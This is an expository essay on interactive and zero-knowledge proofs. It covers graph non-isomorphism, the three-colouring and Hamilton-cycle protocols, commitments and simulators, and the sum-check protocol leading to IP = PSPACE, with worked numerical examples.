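# How interactive and probabilistically checkable proofs convince without explaining

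## What an interactive proof is and how a weak checker can be convinced

An interactive proof is a procedure in which one party, the prover, convinces another, the verifier, that a claim is true by answering questions about it. The prover may have enormous computing power, and the verifier has no reason to trust it. The verifier is weak by comparison, but it can toss coins, ask questions and check answers, and at the end it accepts or rejects the claim.

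Such a procedure can give the verifier excellent grounds for accepting a claim without showing why the claim is true. This matters in practice now that AI systems produce results that people want to use but cannot easily follow. In the MIT lecture notes *Self-Proving LLMs*, Gozon and Tian (2026) treat large language models as powerful provers that should not be trusted unchecked, and look to interactive proofs to check their output.

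### Written proofs and witnesses

A familiar proof is a text that a reader checks line by line, confirming that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by an accepted rule. Finding the proof may take years, but checking it is routine. *Probabilistic Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 1994) emphasizes that verification gives a proof its value, and that a proof system can be defined by its verification procedure alone. Most written proofs also give reasons, so a reader who follows one can often say why the theorem holds and try the same idea elsewhere, but a definition based only on verification does not require this.

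Complexity theorists sort problems by how hard they are to solve and how hard their solutions are to check. The class P, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains, contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300. But if a prover supplies a list of 300 names, the verifier has only 44,850 pairs to look up. The list is called a witness, which is a piece of data that lets anyone check the claim quickly. Whether P and NP are the same class is still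 an open question, though most researchers expect that they differ.

A witness usually reveals more than whether the claim is true. For example, the obvious way to prove that a road network has a round trip through every town exactly once is to show the trip, but this gives the verifier a whole route when it needed only one bit, yes or no. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) used this example in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* to ask how much a prover has to reveal.

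The list of names proves that a group of 300 mutual friends exists, but there is no obvious short document that would prove that no such group exists. The class PSPACE includes both kinds of claim. It contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation runs. This includes all of NP, because a machine can try the possible witnesses one at a time, erasing each before writing the next. Researchers widely believe that PSPACE is strictly larger than NP, which would mean that it contains claims with no short witness.

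### The two guarantees

An interactive proof must satisfy two conditions, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that if the claim is true, an honest prover, one that follows the rules, can convince the verifier with high probability. Soundness means that if the claim is false, the verifier accepts with at most some small probability, whatever strategy the prover uses. The soundness error is the highest probability with which any cheating prover can succeed. In Goldreich's version of the definition, the honest prover always succeeds and the soundness error is at most one half. Repeating the proof reduces this error quickly.

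An ordinary NP witness is the simplest case of this scheme, with one message, no coin tosses and no error. The interactive version gives up certainty. In return, the verifier needs to know nothing about the prover, including its program and motives, because the soundness condition covers every possible strategy. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, the full journal version of the 1985 paper, observe that the verifier need only trust the randomness of its own coin tosses.

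### Telling two graphs apart

The standard example concerns graphs. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, joining some pairs of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the vertices of one can turn it into the other. That relabelling is a witness, and a verifier can check it edge by edge. Showing that no relabelling works is harder. Graphs with only twenty vertices allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ relabellings. Drecun (2026) notes in *An algorithmic construction of Nullstellensatz certificates for graph automorphism groups* that nobody knows of a polynomial-size certificate that would rule out every relabelling for every pair of non-isomorphic graphs.

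Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found an interactive proof for the opposite claim, in which the prover claims that two graphs, G₀ and G₁, are not isomorphic. Both parties have the graphs. One round runs as follows.

1. The verifier tosses a coin in secret and picks G₀ or G₁ accordingly.
2. It relabels the vertices of that graph at random, with every relabelling equally likely, and sends the result, H, to the prover.
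3. The prover replies with one bit, naming the graph from which H came.
4. The verifier compares the bit with its coin and rejects if they differ.

Two graphs with four vertices show how this works. Let G₀ be a path, with edges 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, and let G₁ be a star, with edges 1–2, 1–3 and 1–4. Suppose the coin picks the path and the relabelling sends 1 to 3, 2 to 1, 3 to 4 and 4 to 2. The prover receives H, with edges 3–1, 1–4 and 4–2. No vertex has three neighbours, so H cannot be a copy of the star, and the prover answers "G₀". The verifier could work this out alone for graphs this small, but may be unable to for large ones. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a strong enough prover can always tell which one was chosen, because H is a copy of exactly one of them, so completeness is perfect.

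Now suppose that the prover is lying and both graphs are paths, say 1–2–3–4 and 2–4–1–3. Reversing a path gives the same graph, so the 24 relabellings of its four vertices produce 12 different graphs, each in two ways. The verifier therefore sends each of the 12 with probability 1/12, whether the coin picked G₀ or G₁. In general, if the graphs are isomorphic, H has the same distribution whichever way the coin fell. The prover learns nothing about the coin from H, so it can only guess, and it is right half the time.

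To make a lie less likely to succeed, the verifier plays 20 rounds with fresh coins and relabellings, and accepts only if all 20 answers are right. A lying prover passes with probability 2⁻²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. Another 20 rounds would bring that to about one in a trillion. The work grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the soundness error halves with each one.

That figure is the chance that a false claim passes the test. The chance that a claim which has passed is false also depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand. A verifier who initially gave the claim a 1 per cent chance of being true should, after 20 correct answers, put the odds at roughly 10,600 to 1 in favour. Someone who began with a lower estimate would want more rounds, which take little work.

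The guarantee depends on the verifier hiding its coin flip and relabelling the graph carefully. If the prover can see or predict the coin, it can answer correctly every time, whatever the graphs are. Careless relabelling is nearly as bad. If the verifier only ever swapped two labels, the graph it sent would still look like the one it had picked, and a cheating prover could often tell which one that was.

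This reasoning holds however powerful the prover is. Even a cheating prover with unlimited time has to guess, because the answer is not in the message. Many practical systems offer a weaker guarantee. Complexity theorists call them arguments, meaning proof systems that are sound only against cheating provers with limited computing power, usually under a cryptographic assumption. Goldreich points out that arguments can need much less communication, but the verifier's decision is then only as reliable as the assumption about what the prover cannot compute.

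The honest prover in the graph protocol needs only a way to test whether two graphs are isomorphic, not unlimited power. *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions* (Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz, 2026) gives the best general method to date, which takes $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps for graphs with $n$ vertices. This is more than any polynomial but far fewer steps than trying all relabellings. On graphs that come up in practice, the gap in computing power between prover and checker is even smaller, and Drecun remarks that one could call graph isomorphism solved for practical purposes. The example is therefore modest, but it is useful because every step is visible and the soundness argument would be the same if the prover were vastly stronger.

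### Why the verifier needs coins and a conversation

Without randomness, the exchange would have no advantage over an ordinary witness. Goldreich explains that if the verifier tosses no coins, the claim and the earlier answers determine each question it asks, so the prover can work out the whole conversation in advance and send a transcript of all the messages. The verifier then checks that each question is the one it would have asked and that the conversation ends in acceptance. This transcript is a short witness, which puts the claim back in NP.

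Even when the verifier can toss coins, an interactive proof can go beyond NP only if it allows a small chance of accepting a false claim. If the soundness error were exactly zero, no sequence of coin tosses could lead the verifier to accept a false claim, so a single accepting conversation, recorded with its coin tosses, would be an NP witness.

Randomness alone does not seem to be enough. A prover could send a single document, which the verifier then tests at random without asking anything further. *Can We Break Fine-Grained and NP-Hardness Barriers if We've Seen the Graph* (2026) says that nobody knows whether graph non-isomorphism has a proof of this kind. In the graph protocol, the order of the steps matters. The verifier first fixes a secret, then asks a question that depends on it, and then the prover answers.

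Interactive proofs have two independent origins, both in 1985. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues contrasted proofs that one can write down in a book with proofs that one can explain in class, where listeners ask questions at the crucial points. Their first example applies the graph protocol's method to numbers. The prover claims that a number x is not a square in arithmetic modulo m. The verifier sends a series of random squares, some of which it has secretly multiplied by x, and asks which ones are still squares. If x is a square, the prover cannot tell the two kinds apart and has to guess. László Babai proposed "Arthur–Merlin games", in which the verifier, Arthur, shows all its coin tosses to the prover, Merlin. The graph protocol would fail if the prover could see the verifier's tosses, but Goldwasser and Michael Sipser soon proved that any claim with a secret-coin proof also has an open-coin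 proof, which uses a different protocol. Later work showed that the claims that can be proved interactively are exactly those in PSPACE.

### Conviction and understanding

Conviction here means having good grounds to accept a claim, with a known limit on the chance that a false one would have passed. Understanding means being able to say why the claim holds and apply those reasons to other questions. Someone who notices that the star has a vertex with three neighbours and the path has none understands why the two graphs differ, and can look for the same feature in the next pair. After 20 rounds, the verifier has 20 relabelled graphs and 20 bits. These don't identify any feature that separates the two graphs, so the verifier has to start again for a new pair.

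When the prover is honest, each bit it sends repeats a coin toss that the verifier already had on record. The verifier learns only that the prover could tell how each coin landed, and this is what convinces it.

Written proofs do not guarantee understanding either. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a new graduate student on a handwritten manuscript by Johan Håstad, until every step seemed to check. Sipser, Fortnow's adviser, then asked for the intuition behind the proof, and Fortnow "had nothing". Fortnow understood the result only years later, when writing a different proof of it with Sophie Laplante. The manuscript may well have contained the reasons all along, whereas the prover in the graph protocol never sends any.

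In some protocols, the verifier provably learns nothing except that the claim is true. This property is called zero knowledge, and it means that the verifier could have produced a transcript that looks the same without the prover's help. Knowledge in this technical sense is narrower than information and different from understanding. Goldwasser and colleagues count a message as knowledge only if it conveys the result of a computation that the recipient could not feasibly have done. A string of random bits does not qualify, but the list of 300 mutual friends does, even though it does not explain why such a group exists.

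The graph protocol has this property only if the verifier follows the rules. An honest verifier could write a convincing transcript alone, by filling in its own coin tosses as the prover's answers. But Gozon and Tian describe how a dishonest verifier can learn more by sending a third graph of unknown origin. From the prover's reply, it learns something about whether that graph is isomorphic to G₀ or G₁, which it may have had no feasible way to work out. The remedy is to make the verifier first prove, in zero knowledge, that it made the graph it sends by relabelling G₀ or G₁. For protocols without a theorem establishing zero knowledge, "the verifier learned nothing about why" is only an observation about what the messages contain, and a cleverer reader might find more in them.

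## Proving that a graph can be coloured without showing the colouring

A three-colouring of a graph gives each vertex one of three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Finding one in a large graph seems hard, but a colouring is a witness, because anyone who has it can check it edge by edge. Showing the colouring, however, gives it away. In *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, first presented in 1986, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed how to prove that a colouring exists while keeping it hidden. Their protocol hides the colouring even from a verifier that breaks the rules, and it extends to every claim in NP.

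### One round of the protocol

The simplest version uses locked boxes. Both parties have the graph, which has n vertices and m edges, and the prover also has a three-colouring.

1. The prover shuffles the three colours at random. For example, every red vertex becomes blue, every blue one green and every green one red. There are six possible shuffles, counting the one that changes nothing.
2. It puts each vertex's new colour in a box with that vertex's number on it, locks all n boxes and gives them to the verifier without the keys.
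3. The verifier picks one of the m edges at random.
4. The prover hands over the keys to the two boxes at the ends of that edge.
5. The verifier opens them and rejects unless they contain two different colours.

A prover with a valid colouring passes every time. If the graph has no three-colouring, at least one of the m edges has a fault however the prover fills the boxes. The verifier picks a faulty edge with probability at least 1/m, so a cheating prover passes all k rounds with probability at most (1 − 1/m)^k.

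A graph of four vertices with an edge between every pair has six edges and needs four colours. A prover who falsely claims to have coloured it with three does best by giving two vertices the same colour. Only the edge between them then exposes the cheating, so the prover passes a round with probability 5/6. The chance of passing 76 rounds in a row is below one in a million. For a graph with 100 edges, a cheating prover passes k rounds with probability at most 0.99^k, which falls to one in a million after about 1,375 rounds. Goldreich and colleagues specify m² rounds for a graph with m edges, or 10,000 for this one, which makes the soundness error smaller than one in 10⁴³.

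The prover has to shuffle the colours again in every round. If it kept the same colouring throughout, the verifier could ask for one edge after another and soon piece the whole colouring together. With a new shuffle each time, the two opened boxes show a random pair of different colours, and red in one round has no connection with red in the next.

### Replacing the boxes with commitments

Two computers can replace the boxes with a cryptographic tool called a commitment scheme. The scheme must be hiding, meaning that the receiver learns nothing about the contents before the sender opens the commitment, and binding, meaning that the sender cannot open it in two different ways (Vadhan, 2007, *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge*).

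In the colouring protocol, the prover encrypts each vertex's colour together with a fresh random string and sends the results as commitments. To open a commitment, the prover reveals the colour and the string, and the verifier repeats the encryption to check that the result matches. Two different colours never give the same result, so the prover cannot change a colour after hearing which edge the verifier has picked. Without the random strings, the verifier could discover the colours by encrypting all three itself and comparing the results with the commitments.

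Commitments of this kind exist if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, even on randomly chosen outputs. Multiplying two large primes is a common candidate. Nobody has proved that any function is one-way, and a proof would also show that P and NP differ. The protocol's secrecy therefore depends on an assumption that most of modern cryptography also depends on.

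No commitment scheme is secure against both a sender and a receiver with unlimited computing power. If only one colour fits a commitment, such a receiver can find it by trying every random string. If all three colours fit, such a sender can find a way to open the commitment as any of them. The designer therefore has to choose which side to protect completely. Commitments that bind every sender give an interactive proof, which is sound against any prover but hides the colouring only from verifiers with limited computing power. Commitments that hide their contents from every receiver give an argument, which is sound only against provers with limited computing power.

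### What the simulator shows

The formal definition of zero knowledge makes "the verifier learns nothing" precise. For every efficient strategy a verifier might follow, honest or not, there must be an efficient program, called a simulator, that receives only the graph and produces a record of the exchange. The record covers everything the verifier sees, including its own coin tosses, and must be indistinguishable from a real one by any efficient test.

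The simulator has no colouring, so in each round it prepares an answer for one edge, which works only if the verifier asks about that edge.

1. It picks an edge at random, along with two different colours.
2. It commits to those colours at the two ends of the edge, and to a meaningless value, 0, at every other vertex.
3. It runs the verifier's program on these commitments to see which edge the program requests.
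4. If the request matches the prepared edge, the simulator opens the two commitments, adds the round to the record and moves on.
5. If not, it throws the attempt away, resets the verifier's program to its state at the start of the round and tries again with new choices. Cryptographers call this rewinding.

Because the commitments hide their contents, the verifier's request can hardly depend on which edge the simulator prepared, so the two match about once in m attempts. For a graph with 100 edges, the simulator needs about 100 attempts per round, or 137,500 for all 1,375 rounds. Each round of the finished record contains a full set of commitments, two of them opened to show a random pair of different colours. The record differs from a real one only in the unopened commitments, which hold meaningless values. Goldreich and colleagues prove that any efficient test able to detect this difference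 could also be used to break the encryption.

Suppose a verifier could efficiently extract a colouring, or even a hint about one, from its exchange with the prover. It could then apply the same method to a simulated record and do just as well without contacting the prover. So once the verifier accepts that the claim is true, it can efficiently compute alone anything that the exchange would help it compute.

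A real prover with no colouring cannot cheat in the same way, because it cannot rewind the verifier. It gets one attempt per round, and the verifier rejects at the first failure. The verifier is convinced because it chose each edge itself after the prover had committed to the colours. A transcript would not convince someone who took no part, because they did not make those choices.

The argument depends on running the rounds one after another. If the prover sent the commitments for all k rounds at once, the simulator would have to guess k edges correctly in a single attempt, with a chance of about one in m^k. Goldreich and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a related protocol, whose rounds intuitively seem safe to run together. One remedy is for the verifier to commit to all its edges before the prover sends anything.

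### From colourings to theorems

Three-colouring is NP-complete, so a computer can efficiently translate any NP claim into a graph that has a three-colouring exactly when the claim is true. The standard translation has two stages. The first turns the procedure for checking a witness into a logical formula of many short conditions, each requiring at least one of three terms to be true. Some setting of the variables satisfies all the conditions exactly when a valid witness exists.

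The second stage turns the formula into a graph. The corners of a triangle define the three colours as "true", "false" and "neutral". Each variable gets two vertices, one for the variable and one for its opposite. Edges join these two vertices to each other and to the neutral corner, so one must be coloured "true" and the other "false". Each condition gets a small group of extra vertices that has a valid colouring only if at least one of the condition's three terms is true.

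The translation also converts a witness into a colouring, so a prover that already has a witness needs no unusual computing power. It translates the claim, colours the graph and runs the protocol.

A formal proof is also a witness, since the work of checking it grows only polynomially with its length. "This theorem has a formal proof of at most N lines" is therefore an NP claim, provided that N counts towards the size of the problem and the length of each line is limited. Without a limit on line length, the witness could be arbitrarily long.

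In *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, an address to the 1986 International Congress of Mathematicians, Blum (1987) drew the general conclusion that anyone who knows a formal proof of any theorem can convince others of this without revealing the proof. Blum's example was Fermat's Last Theorem, which was then unproved. Afterwards the verifier can be almost certain that the theorem holds, but would have to start from scratch to prove it to anyone else. The verifier does learn an upper limit on the proof's length, though the prover chooses this limit and can set it well above the actual length.

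Blum also gave a protocol that needs far fewer rounds. It proves that a graph has a Hamilton cycle, a round trip that visits every vertex exactly once. The prover places the vertices in numbered boxes in random order. For each pair of these boxes, it prepares another box containing 1 if an edge joins the two vertices and 0 if not. The verifier receives all the boxes locked, then tosses a coin to decide which ones the prover must open. The prover opens either all of them, to show that they describe the right graph, or only the pair boxes along the round trip, to show that each contains a 1. Opening all the boxes reveals a shuffled copy of a graph that the verifier already had, while opening only the pair boxes along the round trip reveals a cycle through unnamed vertices.

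If a prover could answer both requests for the same set of boxes, anyone could combine the two answers to work out the round trip. A prover that doesn't know a round trip therefore fails each round at least half the time, and its chance of passing 20 rounds is below one in a million. Blum's simulator needs only two attempts per round on average.

Researchers have since built working versions for Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh created zkPi, which strictly speaking produces arguments rather than proofs. It won a US National Security Agency prize. According to SoS-VO's *2025 Best Scientific Cybersecurity Paper Competition Winner*, zkPi could prove 57.9 per cent of the theorems in Lean's standard library and 14.1 per cent of those in its main mathematical library in zero knowledge, taking at most four and a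 half minutes for each.

Zero-knowledge proofs still take a lot of computation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, ran an existing Lean checker inside software that produces a zero-knowledge proof of whatever it computes. They tested three very simple theorems, including n + m = m + n, and generating each zero-knowledge proof took between 15 and 19 minutes. Verifying each one took almost 0.3 seconds, whereas Lean could check the original proof in under 3 milliseconds. The main benefit is secrecy, although two of the three zero-knowledge proofs were also much smaller than the Lean originals, at about 4 kilobytes each compared with 58 and 61.

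### What the verifier may still gain

ILLC's *Proving Everything While Revealing Nothing* (2026), an introduction in a student magazine, points out that the simulator works without a witness, and concludes that the verifier learns only that the claim is true, not why. This is right about what the exchange adds, because a verifier that could efficiently work out an explanation afterwards could also have done so beforehand, given that the claim is true. But the verifier may already have understood why the claim is true. For example, if the vertices of a graph fall into two groups, with edges only between the groups, two colours are enough, and an efficient verifier can find this out alone.

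The guarantee also depends on how much computing time the verifier has. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a judge who must decide whether a record is real or simulated. In perfect zero knowledge, the two kinds of record have identical distributions, so no judge can do better than guess. In statistical zero knowledge, they differ so slightly that a judge with a reasonable number of samples can't reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited time. The colouring proof achieves computational zero knowledge, in which only judges with limited time fail.

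Three-colouring is unlikely to have a proof that meets the stronger standards of perfect or statistical zero knowledge. Goldwasser and colleagues cite results showing that if any NP-complete problem had such a proof, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. This hierarchy is a series of complexity classes built on NP, each containing the one before, and most researchers believe that it never stops growing.

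Secrecy matters less against a verifier with unlimited time, because it could find a colouring without help. A more realistic worry is that a verifier stores the commitments and breaks them years later, when better methods are available, revealing the prover's own colouring. Commitments that hide their contents even from a verifier with unlimited time remove this risk, but they make the protocol an argument instead of a proof.

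Even for an efficient verifier, "could have computed it alone" allows for some extra work. The simulator for the colouring protocol takes about m times as long as the real exchange, where m is the number of edges. Goldreich and colleagues call this ratio knowledge-tightness and consider it the most important measure of a protocol's efficiency. With 100 edges, the theorem allows the exchange to cut the verifier's computing time by a factor of about 100. A graph that encodes a long formal proof could have billions of edges, which would make the guarantee much looser. In Blum's protocol the ratio is about two, whatever the size of the graph.

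A zero-knowledge proof still reveals that a claim is true, and that alone can be valuable information. In March 2026, Google researchers announced in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) that a quantum computer could break a widely used form of encryption with far fewer resources than expected. They published a zero-knowledge proof that they had suitable circuits, but kept the circuits secret. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that this let others verify the estimates without learning the details of the attack. Bischoff (2026) reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that Google estimated the attack would need 1,175 logical qubits, the units of quantum information, and more than two million Toffoli gates, a type of logical operation.

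About two months later, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) presented circuits with around 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google's and 6.5 to 10 per cent fewer Toffoli gates. An open challenge then beat Google's figures on both counts, with 1,162 qubits and about 1.68 million gates, according to *ECDSA.Fail* (2026), although its counting rules differ slightly from Google's.

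Craig Gidney, who found the original improvement and helped publish the proof, had expected the secret to come out within the year. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) argues that knowing a solution exists is sometimes enough to find it, because people then know the problem is worth working on. Announcing a secret also attracts attention to it. However, this case doesn't show how much that knowledge helped. Gidney says that the key technique was already in one of the team's earlier papers, and that Schrottenloher worked it out from there. Nothing suggests that the zero-knowledge proof itself leaked the circuits.

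That proof had a different fault at first. Keegan Ryan of the security company Trail of Bits found a bug in Google's code that let it accept false claims. Bischoff's example is a proof that an attack could work with no Toffoli gates, which is impossible. Google corrected the code in April. Soundness protects the verifier only if the checking software is correct.

Many exchanges are not zero-knowledge but still reveal very little, and researchers have tried to measure how much. *Quantifying Knowledge Complexity* (Goldreich and Petrank, 1997) compares several messages about a large number N that is the product of two secret primes. The verifier gains no knowledge from a string of random bits. If the prover sends the two primes, the verifier gains a great deal, including the ability to find square roots modulo N.

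Other messages convey an intermediate amount of knowledge. The prover might send a number that isn't a square modulo N but passes a quick test that all squares pass. Half of the numbers that pass this test are non-squares, so the verifier could have found one half the time by picking at random, and the message conveys about one bit of knowledge. Small amounts of knowledge can also add up. Suppose the prover agrees to reveal the last binary digit of a square root of any square the verifier chooses. Each answer reveals little, but the verifier can find the prime factors of N with as many answers as N has binary digits.

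An early measure of knowledge compared the distributions of real and simulated records. It gave odd results, such as assigning only one bit to a prover that showed a whole round trip through a graph half the time and sent nothing otherwise. Goldreich and Petrank prefer to count the bits a helper would have to send the simulator for it to produce a convincing record. They also consider a simulator that gets no help but produces good records only part of the time. If one record in eight is good, the exchange counts as three bits, since 2³ is 8. Their two measures never differ by more than four bits.

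Both measures count what the verifier has become able to compute, which is only part of understanding. A prover that shows its three-colouring of a large, difficult graph can reveal many bits by either measure, yet the verifier may still be unable to explain why the graph can be three-coloured.

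## Checking an enormous count or game result with the sum-check protocol

A valid three-colouring of a graph proves that one exists, but nobody knows a comparably short proof that a graph has none, or that it has exactly 5,216,730. Checking a count directly means trying every assignment of colours to vertices, and the number of assignments grows exponentially with the size of the graph. In 1989 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found an interactive proof for counts of this kind. Their sum-check protocol writes the count as a sum of a polynomial's values. The prover and verifier then work through the variables one at a time, until the verifier only has to compute a single value of the polynomial.

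### Turning a formula into a polynomial

A logical formula with n true-or-false variables has 2ⁿ possible settings. Arithmetic can replace logic if 1 stands for true and 0 for false. "NOT a" becomes 1 − a, "a AND b" becomes ab, and "a OR b" becomes a + b − ab. Complexity theorists call this translation arithmetisation. For example, "(a OR b) AND NOT c" becomes (a + b − ab)(1 − c). This polynomial equals 1 at the three settings that satisfy the formula and 0 at the other five, so its values at all eight settings add up to 3, the number of solutions.

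The polynomial also has values at points where the formula is undefined. For example, it equals 4 at a = 2, b = 3 and c = 5. These extra values make checking possible. Two formulas may differ at only one of their 2ⁿ settings, and a verifier that tried random settings would almost never find it. But if two different polynomials in one variable have degree at most d, meaning that neither contains a power higher than d, they agree at no more than d points. They therefore almost always have different values at a random point from a large range.

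To limit the size of the numbers, both parties calculate modulo a prime p, keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. They choose p larger than 2ⁿ so that two different counts never leave the same remainder.

### One variable at a time

Let g be a polynomial in n variables, with degree at most d in each. The prover claims that the values of g at all 2ⁿ inputs made of 0s and 1s add up to C.

1. The prover sends a polynomial g₁(X) in one variable. If the prover is honest, this is the sum of g(X, x₂, …, xₙ) over all 0/1 values of the other variables.
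2. The verifier checks that g₁ has degree at most d and that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = C. If either check fails, it rejects.
3. The verifier picks a random number r₁ from 0 to p − 1, called a challenge, and sends it to the prover. The prover must now show that g(r₁, x₂, …, xₙ), summed over the remaining variables, gives g₁(r₁).
4. They repeat these steps for the second variable, with g₁(r₁) in place of C, and then for each of the others.
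5. After n rounds, every variable has a random value. The verifier computes g(r₁, …, rₙ) itself and accepts only if this equals the value of the prover's last polynomial at rₙ.

Suppose the claimed total is wrong. The correct g₁ would fail the check in step 2 because it gives the true total, so a cheating prover has to send a different polynomial. The two polynomials agree at no more than d of the p possible challenges, so with probability at least 1 − d/p, the prover begins the next round with another false claim, about a sum half as long. In each of the n rounds, the chance that a false claim leads to a true one is at most d/p, so the soundness error is at most nd/p.

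A dishonest prover that never gets lucky ends up making a false claim about one value of g, which the verifier can check by computing that value. MIT's *SumCheck* (2026) shows why this last step is essential, using a small example in which a dishonest message passes every earlier check.

For a formula with 100 variables, each occurring at most ten times, the sum has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ terms. A computer adding a billion of them per second would need 40 trillion years. In the protocol, the prover sends at most 1,100 numbers and the verifier sends 100. With a prime close to 2¹²⁸, the soundness error is below one in 10³⁵.

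### A worked example

Let g(x, y, z) = 2x³ + xz + yz, and let p be 101. At the eight 0/1 inputs, g takes the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 2 and 4, which add up to 12. An honest prover computes its first message by keeping x as a variable X and adding up g over the four 0/1 choices of y and z. The four terms are 2X³, 2X³ + X, 2X³ and 2X³ + X + 1, which add up to 8X³ + 2X + 1.

The table compares this prover with one who claims the total is 13. The verifier's challenges are 2, 3 and 6 in both cases.

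| Round | Prover's claim | Message | Values at 0 and 1 | Challenge | Value at challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, honest | 12 | 8X³ + 2X + 1 | 1 + 11 = 12 | 2 | 69 |
| 2, honest | 69 | 34 + X | 34 + 35 = 69 | 3 | 37 |
| 3, honest | 37 | 16 + 5X | 16 + 21 = 37 | 6 | 46 |
| 1, cheating | 13 | 8X³ + 3X + 1 | 1 + 12 = 13 | 2 | 71 |
| 2, cheating | 71 | 34 + 3X | 34 + 37 = 71 | 3 | 43 |
| 3, cheating | 43 | 16 + 11X | 16 + 27 = 43 | 6 | 82 |

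Finally, the verifier computes g(2, 3, 6) = 16 + 12 + 18 = 46, which matches the honest prover's final value but not the 82 that the cheating prover committed to.

The cheating prover's first message agrees with the honest one only at 0. If the verifier had picked 0, the prover could have answered honestly from then on, and the verifier would have accepted the false total. A better cheating prover could make the first message agree with the honest one at three points, because x occurs to the third power, but at only one point in each later round. Its chance of success is at most 5/101, just under 5 per cent. The general formula gives a looser limit of 9/101, because it applies the highest degree to every variable. With a prime near 2¹²⁸ instead of 101, the chance would be less than one in 10³⁷.

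The prover must not be able to predict the challenges. If it knew that the first would be 2, it could send 8X³ − X² + 4X + 1. This polynomial passes the check for a total of 13 and has the correct value, 69, at 2, so the prover could answer every later question truthfully. Once the prover has sent its message, the verifier can safely reveal the challenge. This makes sum-check an open-coin protocol, unlike the graph protocol, which depends on a coin that stays hidden.

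The verifier computes g only once, at a point that is not one of the eight inputs in the sum. It learns a little more than the total, because the first message shows that inputs with x = 0 contribute 1 and inputs with x = 1 contribute 11. For a formula, the same message would give the number of solutions in which the first variable is false and the number in which it is true, so the protocol is not zero-knowledge. The verifier then replaces the first variable with a random number, so later messages no longer count solutions.

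If the claimed total is zero, the protocol proves that a formula has no solutions, so it can show that a graph has no three-colouring. Goldreich notes that there are interactive proofs for every claim that an NP witness does not exist.

### From counting to perfect play

Researchers had previously had reason to doubt that interaction could achieve this much, partly because of a 1987 result about computations that can query an oracle, a source of answers, but not inspect it. The course notes *Lecture Notes 22* date the counting protocol to 13 December 1989. By 26 December, Adi Shamir had extended it to all of PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory. He published the proof in *IP = PSPACE* (1992).

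Many PSPACE problems are about games. In a simple game, one player picks x to be 0 or 1, a second player sees it and picks y to be 0 or 1, and the second player wins if x and y differ. The claim that the second player can always win can be written as "for every x there is a y such that x and y differ". Arithmetisation can also handle "for every" and "there is".

- The condition that x and y differ becomes (x + y − xy)(1 − xy).
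- "There is a y" applies the rule for OR to the values at y = 0 and y = 1. These are x and 1 − x, so the result is 1 − x + x².
- "For every x" multiplies the values at x = 0 and x = 1. Both are 1, so the result is 1 and the claim is true.

Each of these steps can double the degree of the polynomial in the remaining variables. After 50 steps, a message could need more than a quadrillion coefficients. Alexander Shen's simplified version of the proof avoids this by replacing higher powers of a variable with the variable itself. The numbers 0 and 1 equal all their own powers, so the polynomial keeps the same values when the variables are 0 or 1. In the example, 1 − x + x² becomes 1. The verifier checks each replacement with another random challenge, and the number of rounds grows roughly with the square of the number of variables.

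Every problem with an interactive proof is in PSPACE. A machine with polynomial memory can work through every possible conversation, reusing its memory each time, and calculate the best chance any prover has of persuading the verifier. In *Lecture 14*, Barrington and Maciel (2000) find the equality of IP and PSPACE surprising because a verifier that only asks random questions is as useful as a clever opponent in a game.

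Chess has the same structure as the small game. White can force a win if White has a move such that, for every reply by Black, White has another move, and so on until checkmate. Scott Aaronson's essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains that complexity theory applies to such a game only when it is generalised to an n × n board. If the number of moves has a polynomial limit, deciding who wins is PSPACE-complete, meaning that the problem is in PSPACE and every other PSPACE problem translates into it. Without a limit, the problem is complete for exponential time, which researchers believe is a larger class.

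Suppose a prover claims that White can force a win within a million moves from some position on a 1,000 × 1,000 board. A written strategy would need an answer to every line of play open to Black, and there may be exponentially many. After running the protocol, the verifier can be almost certain that the claim is true, but still cannot play the winning moves. The first message does reveal which values of the first binary digit of White's opening move can lead to a win, but the verifier then replaces that digit with a random number, so the remaining messages concern "positions" that could not occur on any board.

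The verifier could still win with the prover's continuing help, by asking at each turn for a move and a proof that the resulting position is winning. Without the prover, it would be no better at choosing moves than before.

A proof that a player can win may be easy to understand and still not help that player find the winning move. *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (2019) describes a game in which the first player presents a logical circuit. The second player wins by naming an input that makes the circuit output 1. If the second player fails, the first player must name such an input to win. In principle, the second player can always win, because either a suitable input exists and the second player can name it, or none exists and the first player can't name one either. But a first player who built the circuit around a secret input would beat any opponent who could not find it.

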